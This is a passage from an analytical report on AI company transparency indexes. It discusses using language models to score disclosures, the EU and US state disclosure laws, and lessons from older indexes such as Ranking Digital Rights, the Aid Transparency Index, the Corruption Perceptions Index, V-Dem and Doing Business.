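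Questions about whether something exists are easier for AI systems to answer. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model could identify whether researchers had made materials such as data available. On 96 papers, the model's answers matched those of each of two experts about as closely as the experts' answers matched each other. Many of the transparency index's indicators also concern whether something exists, such as whether a company names its computing provider.

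*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) had three models vote on how fully companies document their products, and scored 50 AI models for less than $3. The low price is not evidence of accuracy, and the paper reports no comparison with human scorers. It gave xAI about 80%, whereas the Stanford team gave the company 14 points out of 100 in the same month. The two projects used different questions and weights, so each score could be right by its own criteria, but one could not replace the other in a data series.

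### What cheap scoring could add to a series

The 2025 Stanford edition contained 1,300 scores, and producing that many at the Atlas's prices would cost a few dollars. Using a more capable model to read long reports would cost more, but probably still far less than human scoring. A team could then publish results on the same date every year, even when its members had no time for a full edition.

Automation could also widen coverage. A team could score Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia every year from their public documents, whether or not they agreed to take part, and keep following companies that later fell out of the main index, which would reduce composition effects. But the scores would cover only what companies publish on their own initiative, because reading their websites doesn't get them to disclose anything new.

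AI systems would help most with re-scoring archived documents, because one model could apply the same rules to every year. The model should work only from saved files, because with web search it could find a 2026 page and count it as evidence for 2023. A recent model may also have learned an index's published scores during training and could repeat them instead of judging the evidence. Requiring the model to support every point it awards with a quotation would reduce this risk.

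The archive also has to contain the documents themselves, because a team that saves only a link may score a revised text as if it were the original. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had changed the text of a safety framework but kept the same web address or version label. Three other known versions could no longer be found.

### When the scoring model changes

A scoring model may consistently rate documents higher or lower than experts do. Marino and colleagues found that o3 mini rated documents 0.74 points higher than the experts on average, while the related model o3 rated them 0.19 points lower. If an index switched from o3 mini to o3 between editions, scores on those documents would fall by about 0.9 points out of 5, even if the documents stayed the same.

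The human experts in the same study differed by even more, with one rating about 0.9 points too low on average and another 0.6 too high. The wording of the instructions also matters. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it rated less generously but also agreed less with the experts.

For this reason, an overall agreement rate isn't enough to judge a scorer. Suppose a model gets 10 of each company's 100 indicators wrong, an agreement rate of 90%. If each error is equally likely to add or remove a point, a company's score will typically be off by about 3 points (√10), and the average for 13 companies by less than 1. If every error adds a point, every company's score will be 10 points too high.

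A team can keep using the same scoring model if it downloads and stores the weights, whereas a company can withdraw a model that it offers only through its own service. When Xu and colleagues scored 230 cases again with Gemma 4, one such downloadable model, every answer they received matched the original. An index could also treat the scoring model, instructions and settings as one fixed instrument and record them with its results, as *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) does for automated safety tests.

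An old model will eventually interpret new documents poorly, because they will include terms and techniques that appeared after its training. When a team replaces the model, linking its scores to the new one's would take little more than a second run.

### Companies' own models and documents written for them

The most capable scoring models come from companies that the indexes rate. Zhu used a Claude system to assess frameworks that included Anthropic's, and Xu and colleagues used a Google model to score two other Google models. Neither study tested for favoritism. In the Stanford trial, the Claude-based agent's results for Anthropic were close to its average for all six companies, but the trial tested searching rather than judging.

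Favoritism could also arise indirectly. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to using language models as judges, cites a study titled "LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations". If Anthropic uses Claude to draft its documents, a Claude scorer might prefer them for their style, even if it doesn't favor the company.

Barring each company's model from scoring that company would create another problem, because companies would then have different scorers. A better method would be to have models from several developers score every company and to publish each model's results separately. Even when the models agree, they can be wrong. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of multilingual writing, found that three models' ratings correlated at 0.79 to 0.86 with one another but at only 0.59 to 0.70 with one human rater's. A majority vote like the Atlas's can't remove errors that the models share.

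Companies can also tailor their documents to the scorer. The Stanford team published its agent's instructions, so a company could run them on a draft and revise it until it earned the point. This might produce clearer documents, as IBM's use of the sample answers did, or vague statements that repeat the wording of the criteria. Mamirov and colleagues concede that companies might aim for a high score instead of openness, but argue that they make this harder by requiring specific information.

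*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) describes a defense against systems that game a model acting as judge. The judge first solves the task itself and accepts only answers that match its own. This can't work for most disclosures, because a scoring model can't determine for itself facts such as how much electricity a company used.

A stored model's scores can also become more generous over time as companies learn what earns high scores. To detect that, people would have to score a random sample in every edition without seeing the model's answers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) offers a starting point for safety policies, with 780 judgments covering 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. But companies and models can both learn from published answers, so each edition would also need new cases.

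If two people each scored 100 fresh cases at 5 to 15 minutes per case, they would need about 17 to 50 hours in total. If the model got 10 of them wrong, chance alone could make it look about 3 points too generous or too strict, so a sample of this size would reveal only a large shift.

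## Whether legally required disclosures can supply the data

Automated scoring still needs documents, and until recently AI companies decided which to publish. The European Union has required a public summary of each new model's training data since August 2025. California has required safety documents since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will do so from 2027. If companies comply, researchers could score them on some subjects every year without asking for their help.

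### What companies must publish

| | EU AI Act (training-data summary) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed or used in New York | Same thresholds |
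| Public documents | A summary on an official template | A safety framework and a transparency report | The same two documents | The same two, plus an independent audit report |
| How often | With each new model | Framework reviewed yearly; report with each new or substantially modified model | Same | Same; audit every year |
| Start | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
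| What companies may withhold | Much of the detail about licensed data | Trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Same | Same |

The EU's term "general-purpose AI model" (GPAI model) means much the same as "foundation model". *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page form. Providers give information about themselves and the model, then about each type of data source: public datasets, private data, scraped web pages, user data and synthetic data. In the last part, they explain how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the form is meant as a common minimum and that companies may add more.

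California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten topics. These include capability thresholds, outside testing, the security of model weights and risks from using models inside the company. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

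Developers publish the transparency report when they release the model, and can include it in a system card. Every developer above the computing threshold must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot's effect on one user's mental health therefore falls outside these summaries.

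New York requires the same framework and report, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", a phrase missing from California's text. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Illinois also calls for the risk summaries to be in a machine-readable format, which would suit automated scoring.

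The state thresholds probably exclude some companies that the indexes rate. AI21's Jurassic-2 took 6 × 10²³ operations to train, less than 1% of the threshold. For many other models, outsiders can't tell whether training passed the threshold, because few developers disclose how much computing power they used. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai, but this doesn't show whether any of them broke California's law or were exempt from it. Illinois will make this easier to settle from 2027, when it will require large developers to file a statement with the state and will publish a list of those that have.

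### Which indicators the laws cover

The table compares the duties with the subjects that the three indexes cover.

| Subject | What the laws make public | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (20 Stanford indicators) | Types of source, treatment of copyright opt-outs, removal of illegal content | Payments for licensed data, instructions to data workers, outside access to the data |
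| Computing power and energy (9 Stanford indicators) | At most, that a model exceeded 10²⁶ operations | Exact amounts, hardware, energy use, emissions |
| Use of the model (36 Stanford indicators) | Intended uses and general restrictions | How many people use it and for what, how the company enforces its rules, economic effects |
| Risk assessment (6 safety-index indicators) | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and outside evaluators' involvement | Enough detail to repeat the tests, rewards for finding flaws |
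| Safety frameworks (4 safety-index indicators) | A framework on the ten topics | Numerical thresholds, pledges to pause development |
| Serious incidents (safety and agent indexes) | Anonymous totals published by the states | The company's name and what happened |
| Agent products (8 safety fields) | Facts about the underlying model, if its developer is large enough | Tests and safeguards of the agent itself |

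Legally required disclosures could help most with the training-data indicators. Wan and colleagues aligned their 2025 training-data questions with the EU template and expect an effect in later editions. The 2025 edition came too early to show one, because companies had chosen their flagship models as of May that year and the law gives models already on the market until August 2027 to comply. Even a complete summary under the template won't earn every point. For example, the Stanford team asks what companies paid for licensed data, while the template requires relatively little information about licensed data.

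The laws mainly concern risk assessment and safety frameworks, which are two of the safety index's six domains and make up a third of the overall grade. The experts would still have to judge the quality of the documents. A company can comply by describing how it sets thresholds without setting any that an outsider could measure.

Some of the most interesting information goes only to governments. Every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. New York and Illinois will require the same. All three states exempt these summaries from public-records requests and keep companies' reports of critical safety incidents confidential. California will publish its first anonymous incident totals in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029, but an index can't use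 these to score a particular company. Developers don't have to publish the quarterly summaries, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that they could release redacted versions, which would take little extra work because they have to write the summaries anyway.

The laws would supply the least data for the agent index, where more than half the safety entries are blank. The state laws apply to whoever trains a large model, so a company that builds a sales agent on someone else's model doesn't have to publish anything about the agent. A company that makes both must publish its assessment of the model, but it doesn't have to say how the agent asks for permission or how a user can stop it.

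### What companies published in 2026

In its first year, the EU's duty had little visible effect on the largest companies. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries and found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, although some of these companies had released new models after the duty began. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI's model card for GPT-5 and Google's for Gemini 3 contain very brief descriptions that fall far short of what the template calls for. Google and OpenAI said in January that they were still working out the requirements.

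The researchers did find four summaries from smaller providers and a similar document from Microsoft. They scored these on 242 questions and gave separate marks for transparency and for usefulness to people such as copyright holders.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
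| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

These scores mostly measure how well a provider filled in the form. Bria trained its model only on licensed data, so few of the template's questions applied to it, and the researchers counted only those. It could therefore score well while revealing less than a company that used scraped web pages. The totals also need checking before anyone uses them as a baseline. They are supposed to be averages of the section scores, but Bielik's usefulness total is listed as 71% when its section scores average 83%. One person scored each summary and a second verified the result, so the absence of recorded disagreements is weak evidence that two independent scorers would agree.

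The number of summaries rose quickly once fines became possible. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Two of the researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which had assessed 39 public summaries when enforcement began (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). By then, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had all published something. A later count on the lab's page *GPAI Training Transparency* reached 80.

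The timing suggests that the prospect of fines led developers to publish summaries when the duty alone had not. But part of the increase may come from better searching. The lab found some summaries almost by accident on pages that nothing else pointed to, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act.

The lab reports vague and incomplete answers among the 80. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these companies, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that the office can act on complaints about the summaries but won't audit their contents. Outside researchers may therefore be the only people who regularly compare the summaries.

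California's SB 53 has led developers to publish more text, but not clearly better information. The Future of Life Institute noted in July that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Before the law took effect, Stelling and colleagues had scored 12 companies' frameworks at between 8% and 35%. Scoring the current versions on the same criteria would show whether the longer documents are also stronger, but nobody seems to have done this.

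Zhu compared how openly companies revised their frameworks before and after the law took effect. In three revisions completed before 2026, companies' own accounts failed to clearly identify 60% of the material changes. In five completed afterwards, the figure was 67%. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made reporting worse, but there is no sign that it improved. This is not very surprising, because the law requires companies to justify a revision but not to list what changed.

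Zhu also counted 44 material changes in xAI's June 2026 revision and found no account of them from the company. It is unclear whether this breaks the law, because SB 53 doesn't define a material modification and Zhu applied the term to individual commitments rather than to the framework as a whole. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the state's attorney general. Illinois's audits may partly fill that gap from 2028.

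### Whether mandates make an index more durable

Legal disclosure duties would solve one of the indexes' worst problems, that companies can stop cooperating. Anthropic and Mistral, for example, stopped writing reports for Stanford in 2025 but have since published EU summaries. A team could keep such companies in a fixed panel and score the same fields each year. The three state laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard.

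The redaction rules in the state laws would also help, because researchers often can't tell what a blank entry means. A developer that removes something from a required document must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why, so researchers could record "withheld" and "not found" separately.

One argument against relying on mandates is that companies may treat the legal minimum as the most they need to say. In an early example, PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic gave only broad descriptions in their first disclosures under a separate California law on training data, which asks for a "high-level summary". *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) adds that a company may rationally choose a penalty for saying too little over a copyright suit based on what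 it disclosed.

None of this proves that mandates replace voluntary disclosure, because companies were already saying less about training data before these laws applied. Index teams could look for replacement by comparing disclosure about training data, which the EU template covers, with disclosure about energy use, which it omits. If disclosure rises for training data and falls for energy use, companies may be shifting their effort to what the law requires. A fall in both would suggest a more general cause.

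Companies may also move information between documents. When Anthropic revised its main safety policy in 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document, and Zhu found that its account of the revision didn't connect the two documents. Researchers who read only the main policy would wrongly record those commitments as dropped. Anthropic later removed three earlier versions of a compliance framework from the site where it had published them, leaving only a list of changes that nobody can check against the old texts. Index teams therefore still need to archive the documents that companies are legally required to publish.

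Disclosure requirements may also change for political reasons. New York rewrote the RAISE Act in March 2026, before it had taken effect (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Less than two months later, a state senator introduced a bill to set minimum standards for frameworks (New York State Senate, 2026). California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions that determine which developers the state's law applies to. Congress could also replace the state laws with a national one, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as a stated goal of the US government. The paper also finds that the state proposals that passed were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did.

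A legal change would at least be easier to account for than a quiet change in an index's method, because it has a public date that researchers can mark on a chart. For example, summaries for older models are due by August 2027, and Illinois's first audits will follow in 2028. Scores on those subjects will probably jump at each date, and the jump will reflect what the law required rather than how willing companies are to be open. A company could also gain points just because its revenue passed $500 million.

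An index could deal with this by publishing one score for facts that companies must disclose by law and another for facts they volunteer. The first score would show how well companies comply. The second would still depend largely on goodwill, and it would cover computing power, energy, actual use and most of what the public might want to know about agents. Whenever a law changed, the team would have to move some indicators from one score to the other and recalculate the scores in earlier editions.

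## How older indexes lasted, broke or ended

Publishers in other fields have dealt with lost funding and changing methods for much longer than the AI groups have. The Corruption Perceptions Index dates from 1995, the Aid Transparency Index has scored aid agencies since 2012, and Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology companies since 2015. All three still appear, as do V-Dem's democracy ratings. The World Bank ended its Doing Business report in 2021, although the bank had far more money than any of the other publishers.

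### Ranking Digital Rights

Ranking Digital Rights is the older index most similar to an AI transparency index. Its researchers read the policies of large technology and telecom companies and score what the companies disclose about privacy and freedom of expression. Rebecca MacKinnon founded the project in 2013, according to World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights*, and it developed within New America, a US think tank.

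| Edition | Companies and method |
|---|---|
| 2015 | First index |
| 2017 | 22 companies and 35 indicators; phone makers such as Apple and Samsung enter |
| 2018 | Same standards |
| 2019 | Minor changes to two indicators |
| 2020 (published February 2021) | 26 companies; large revision |
| 2022 | Separate scorecards for technology platforms and telecom companies |
| 2025 | Platforms only |
| 2026 | 12 telecom companies only |

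The standards hardly changed from 2017 to 2019, so those three editions form a short, usable series. Ranking Digital Rights (2023) explains that the team then turned to the companies' business model, which the index had missed. It wrote new indicators on targeted advertising and algorithms and prepared to add Amazon and Alibaba, which also meant covering online shopping and digital assistants. Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2020 Village Booth 59 Ranking Digital Rights* (2020) describes this as the project's largest expansion of its method since the first index.

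The new questions were reasonable, since an assessment of how Google or Facebook treats its users should cover advertising. But the team changed both the questions and the companies in the same edition, as the Stanford researchers did in 2025, so readers can't compare the 2019 and 2020 averages directly.

Ranking Digital Rights' *Past assessments* mentions the 2022 split into separate platform and telecom scorecards. The split solved a smaller problem, since a newly added telecom company can no longer change the platforms' average. Since then, though, the team hasn't published both scorecards in the same year. Three years passed between the last two platform editions and four between the last two telecom editions.

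Ranking Digital Rights has relied mostly on grants. In 2014 it won money from the Knight Foundation's News Challenge to support significant parts of its early work, according to its announcement, *RDR wins the Knight News Challenge!!!* (2014). The Ford Foundation's grant record, *New America Foundation DBA New America*, shows $125,000 for the year from May 2018, and a later Ford record shows $600,000 for the two years from May 2021. The second grant ended in April 2023, and in January 2024 the project moved from New America to the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that rates companies on social and environmental goals. No edition came out in 2023 or 2024. The timing suggests that funding and the move contributed to the gap, but the split and the earlier expansion had also given the team more to do.

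The team was small when the index returned. Ranking Digital Rights' *Acknowledgments* (2025) names five people, not all of them researchers, and credits a manager at a partner organization, Open MIC, with helping to lead the research.

The project left its second host in April 2026, according to Altiorem's directory entry *Ranking Digital Rights*. It now operates independently under a fiscal sponsor, Superbloom Design, a non-profit that gives it a legal home. In Ranking Digital Rights' *RDR embraces autonomy and community power*, the team describes pressure on groups like its own to accept corporate funding, lower their standards or automate their work. On its fundraising page, *Ranking Digital Rights*, the team says it takes no money from technology companies or other corporations. Later in 2026 the project received a major award from a data breach lawsuit. One-off income like this can pay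 for an edition, but the project can't rely on it to schedule the next one.

The telecom edition followed in June 2026. Nine of the 12 companies had become more transparent overall since 2022, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026), although large operators disclosed less about network shutdowns and government censorship demands. The four-year gap makes these changes hard to explain. If a company improved in 2023 because of a new law and later became less transparent, the two scores would show only the net change.

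Researchers and activists in more than 40 countries have adapted the project's methods to local conditions. Some of that work could continue if the original team stopped, but a version with different questions wouldn't extend the original series.

### The Aid Transparency Index

Publish What You Fund, a British charity, rates aid agencies such as government ministries, development banks and United Nations bodies on 35 indicators. Most of the evidence is project data that agencies publish in a common format, the International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI). The charity's software tests the data. For certain indicators, staff also check a random sample of 12 documents or data points, and an agency passes if at least six are satisfactory.

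Publish What You Fund's *2026 Aid Transparency Index Technical Paper* scores many indicators partly by format, giving 16.67 points for information in a PDF, 33.33 for a web page and up to 100 for good IATI data. Agencies that want a high score therefore have to publish in the form that is easiest for the charity to assess. The Stanford team's sample disclosures have a similar effect, but they standardize a report written for the index, while IATI data also serves aid workers and recipient governments, who have their own reasons to want it kept up.

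The charity scores agencies twice in each edition. It sends them detailed feedback after the first round, then scores them again months later and publishes the result. *Aid Transparency Index 2024* (Tilley and Jenkins, 2024) reports that the average score rose by 6.0 points between the two rounds that year. Its chart shows scores repeatedly climbing during an assessment and dropping before the next one begins.

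This is better evidence about cooperation than any AI index has produced. The first-round score roughly reflects what agencies publish when nobody is grading them, and the second reflects what they publish after feedback. Some of the drop between editions may come from new tests, which the charity introduces from time to time and which would lower the next first-round score if they were stricter. But the gain within an edition is measured with the same tests a few months apart. That gain fits the suspicion that companies such as AI21 disclose more while an index team is asking.

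The charity reviews its method periodically and makes changes gradually to try to keep scores comparable over time. The 2024 average was the highest on record even though earlier revisions had made the tests harder, so the agencies probably improved by more than their scores rose. But part of the rise came from new members such as the World Food Programme, which joined in 2024 and scored 84.5.

The index lost its funding despite a careful method, a dozen years of results, and users in governments and newsrooms. Governments and foundations had paid for it, and IATI supported the 2024 edition. Before that edition came out, Devex's *Aid Transparency Index at risk of closure* reported that the charity behind the index needed more money by the end of the year. In March 2025 the charity canceled the 2026 edition. Forster and Tilley (2025), in *Global aid dataset at risk with cancellation of 2026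 Aid Transparency Index*, put the shortfall at $300,000.

The charity revived the index by charging the agencies. Publish What You Fund's *Aid Transparency Index 2026 Accreditation Process* sets a flat fee of £17,000 a year for a two-year cycle. In return, agencies get feedback and training, and those that score at least "fair" get a seal. At about $1.30 to the pound, seven agencies paying £34,000 each over the two years would cover the missing $300,000, though not necessarily the cost of the extra services.

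Letting agencies pay for their own assessment creates a conflict of interest. Publish What You Fund keeps its assessors out of financial discussions, uses the same contract for everyone and has outside reviewers check the findings. These steps protect individual scores fairly well, but the charity still has an interest in keeping its customers, since an agency with a poor grade may not pay again. The conflict isn't entirely new, because the charity lists the European Commission and the Dutch foreign ministry among its past supporters, and both have had agencies or departments in the index.

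Charging could also have let uncooperative donors drop out of the rankings, so the charity kept scoring the major government donors from the 2024 edition whether or not they paid. Those that didn't pay received no feedback, and Publish What You Fund's *Aid Transparency Index verification and review process* warns that their scores might fall as a result. Their published results also omit scores for individual indicators, showing only an overall score and five component scores.

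Agencies taking part for the first time, however, can see their final results before deciding whether to be ranked. Suppose four newcomers score 80, 70, 40 and 30, and the two lowest scorers choose not to be ranked. The published average for newcomers is then 75, although the true average is 55. This may be a sensible way to attract reluctant agencies, but newcomers' results shouldn't be included in an industry average.

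Agencies signed up for the new model, including France's development agency (Cavenett, 2026, *The goal is “Good”*). Cavenett also interviewed Australia's development minister about taking part (2026, *Why does Australia support aid transparency?*). Australia had finished third from last in 2024, so the new model didn't attract only agencies confident of a good result.

The index came out on 4 November 2026 and covered 33 organizations, down from 50. The African Development Bank's public-sector portfolio came first with 98.8 points, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank's Sovereign Portfolio Tops World Transparency Ranking* (2026). Forster (2026), in *Donors promise new partnerships; their data says otherwise*, reported that the three largest donor countries had become less transparent. The score for Germany's development ministry and its agency GIZ fell from 75.2 to 59.7, and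 the score for Britain's foreign office from 82.9 to 69.0.

These falls are more than twice the 6 points that agencies typically gained from feedback in earlier editions, so a lack of feedback alone probably can't explain them. For 2026, the charity also began measuring how promptly agencies published over 24 months instead of 12, so an agency that used to tidy up its data just before each assessment would lose points. This change makes the index harder to game, but some of the fall could reflect an old habit that the charity has only now begun to penalize.

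Forster reports that the US State Department scored 23.5 points below the 2024 score of USAID, the US aid agency. USAID has since left the index, and the State Department is the only US agency still in it. The comparison is useful for judging how open American aid is now. But the State Department's own score fell by only 6.0 points, from 48.6 to 42.6, and most of the 23.5-point gap between the two agencies already existed in 2024.

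### The Corruption Perceptions Index

Transparency International, a non-profit based in Berlin, builds its corruption index by combining other organizations' ratings of how corrupt each country's public sector seems to business people and experts. Because those organizations collect the data, Transparency International can cover about 180 countries every year without running a survey in each one. Governments, the European Union and foundations provide much of its money.

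Until 2011 the scores ran from 0 to 10, and readers couldn't safely use them to follow a country over time. In its later years, the old method used only each source's ranking of the countries. A source's top-ranked country received the highest score that any country it covered had earned in the previous year's index, the next country received the second highest, and so on. If three countries had scored 9, 6 and 3, and all of them then reduced corruption by the same amount, their order would stay the same and they would get 9, 6 and 3 again.

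In 2012 Transparency International began to use the ratings themselves and to convert them to a fixed scale:

score = 45 + 20 × (rating − 2012 mean) / 2012 standard deviation.

If a source had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in 2012, a country with a rating of 6 gets 55 points. If its rating later rises to 7, it gets 65. The formula still uses the 2012 mean and standard deviation, so if every country improves, every score now rises. A country's final score is the average across its sources, and a country needs at least three sources to get one.

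Transparency International tells readers to compare Corruption Perceptions Index scores only from 2012 onward, because it changed its method that year. The change ended comparisons with the previous 17 years of results. The index also moved to a scale from 0 to 100, which makes it harder to join the old and new figures by accident. Transparency International has since kept the new method stable and published the index every year, so the break seems to have done the index little harm.

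The revision didn't remove every false change. If four sources give a country 60, 50, 50 and 40, it scores 50. If the source that gave 40 stops covering the country, the score rises to 53 although nobody's opinion has changed. Transparency International depends on the organizations behind its sources, as the Future of Life Institute depends on SaferAI and outside benchmarks.

### V-Dem

V-Dem, a democracy index whose experts rate overlapping cases, adds a year of ratings each spring and reruns its statistical model on all the data. The new ratings change the model's estimate of how strict the experts are, which can change scores V-Dem published long ago.

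The model may raise a country's scores to compensate for an expert who seems unusually strict. If new experts then rate some of the same years just as strictly, the model will raise the scores by less, and the country's 2015 score will fall in the 2026 release. A reader should therefore take the entire series from the latest release. Adding the newest score to a series downloaded two years earlier would mix two estimates and could create a false change.

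V-Dem revises its figures often, but it numbers its releases and keeps earlier versions available, so a researcher can reproduce an older finding and check whether it still holds in the new data.

The model may not correct the ratings if experts around the world all become more pessimistic at once, because new and returning experts could agree with one another and still rate the present too harshly. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised this possibility in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They found that expert ratings fell during a period when more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little sign of a global decline in democracy. V-Dem's researchers replied that such measures miss subtler damage and that they had found little evidence that their experts were becoming more pessimistic.

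V-Dem started with large grants from Swedish foundations, including Riksbankens Jubileumsfond and the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation. It later added public research funding from Sweden and the European Union. Like the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, it can show funders that thousands of scholars use its data.

### Doing Business

The World Bank first published Doing Business in 2003 and soon began ranking countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Staff asked lawyers, accountants and other local professionals about standard cases, such as the time and cost of registering a small firm. The ranking became famous, and governments set targets for it. The final edition, published in October 2019, covered 190 economies.

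The bank revised the method often, with especially large changes in the mid-2010s. Chile's rank moved between 25th and 57th over about a decade. In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the bank's chief economist, apologized to Chile and said that changes in the method had caused most of its recent fall in rank. Romer left the bank soon after. An outside review that the bank commissioned found no evidence that anyone had manipulated Chile's data for political reasons.

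Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, recalculated the rankings in 2018 with a constant method, and most of the swings in Chile's rank disappeared. They also argued that changes in method explained much of India's celebrated rise. They could recalculate the rankings because the bank had published the separate figures behind its totals. But governments and newspapers had followed the official ranks for years, and the corrected chart reached far fewer people.

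A more serious problem ended Doing Business. In August 2020 the bank paused publication because of data irregularities. A review that December found improper changes affecting four countries: China in the 2018 edition, and Azerbaijan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in the 2020 edition. With the correct data, China would have ranked 85th instead of 78th. The law firm WilmerHale then investigated and concluded in September 2021 that pressure from senior leaders had led staff to improve China's result while the bank was seeking its members' support for more capital. The chief executive at the time denied acting improperly. The bank discontinued the report on the day the findings became public.

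The World Bank gave Doing Business secure funding, but the Bank couldn't easily offend the countries being ranked, because they own it and some paid it for advice on improving their business rules. Pressure from them was more effective because the draft was confidential and each country received a single headline rank, which a small change to a few figures could visibly improve.

The successor, Business Ready, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It has different questions, uses surveys of companies as well as experts, and has no overall ranking. Readers can't use its scores to extend the old series, so the World Bank's long record of business rules stops in 2019.

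### What kept indexes going and what stopped them

| Index | Main source of money | Decisive change | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking Digital Rights | Foundation grants | Large revision for 2020; split in 2022 | Active, with gaps of three to four years in each half |
| Aid Transparency Index | Governments and foundations, then fees | Paid accreditation for 2026 | Active, with fewer agencies |
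| Corruption Perceptions Index | Governments, the EU and foundations | Fixed scale from 2012 | Yearly |
| V-Dem | Research grants and a university | New estimates for all years with each release | Yearly |
| Doing Business | The World Bank | Repeated revisions; irregular data | Ended in 2021 |

The two annual indexes come from Transparency International, which takes nearly all its data from others, and V-Dem, which recruits thousands of experts. Both explicitly address changes of method. Transparency International treats 2012 as the start of its comparable scores, while V-Dem replaces its whole series. Either approach is better than leaving readers to guess which years they can compare.

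Money mattered most in the two cases that look most like the AI indexes, Ranking Digital Rights and the Aid Transparency Index. Both were well known, yet both had trouble paying for work that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not millions. A good reputation evidently doesn't guarantee that funders will renew their support. SDG Communicator's *Navigating the transparency dilemma* (2025) suggests that enthusiasm for aid transparency itself was fading. If so, a better method wouldn't have helped the charity behind the Aid Transparency Index much.

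Secure funding does not guarantee that an index will last. Doing Business ended because people stopped trusting its figures, although its publisher could have paid for it indefinitely. Earlier revisions had already weakened that trust before anyone found the irregularities.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Fees like the Aid Transparency Index's, paid by the organizations being graded, would be risky for an index with only about a dozen subjects. If 33 agencies pay equally, losing one cuts fee income by 3%. With nine companies, the number in the July 2026 safety index, losing one cuts it by 11%. A $300,000 edition would cost each of the nine about $33,000, a trivial sum for Google or OpenAI, but the publisher would know that a harsh grade could lose it that company's fee. The companies could pay several years in advance into a common fund, which would weaken the link between a grade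 and a payment. They might not agree to this, since some already refuse to fill in a form.

An AI index has too few graders to copy V-Dem's statistical model, but a publisher of any size can number its releases, keep the old ones online and issue a corrected history when it finds an error in an earlier score, as V-Dem does. The Stanford team could do this more easily with its yes-or-no decisions than the institute could with its letter grades.

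Missing a year does limited damage to an index of countries, because countries change slowly, but AI products change much faster. Ranking Digital Rights published one platform scorecard in 2022 and the next in April 2025, and ChatGPT came out between them. An AI index with the same gap would have jumped from the period before mass-market chatbots to one in which several companies were releasing agents. Archived documents would fill only part of the gap, because the team couldn't go back and ask the companies for new facts or try the products. For AI, a small edition every year is probably more useful than a thorough one every three years.

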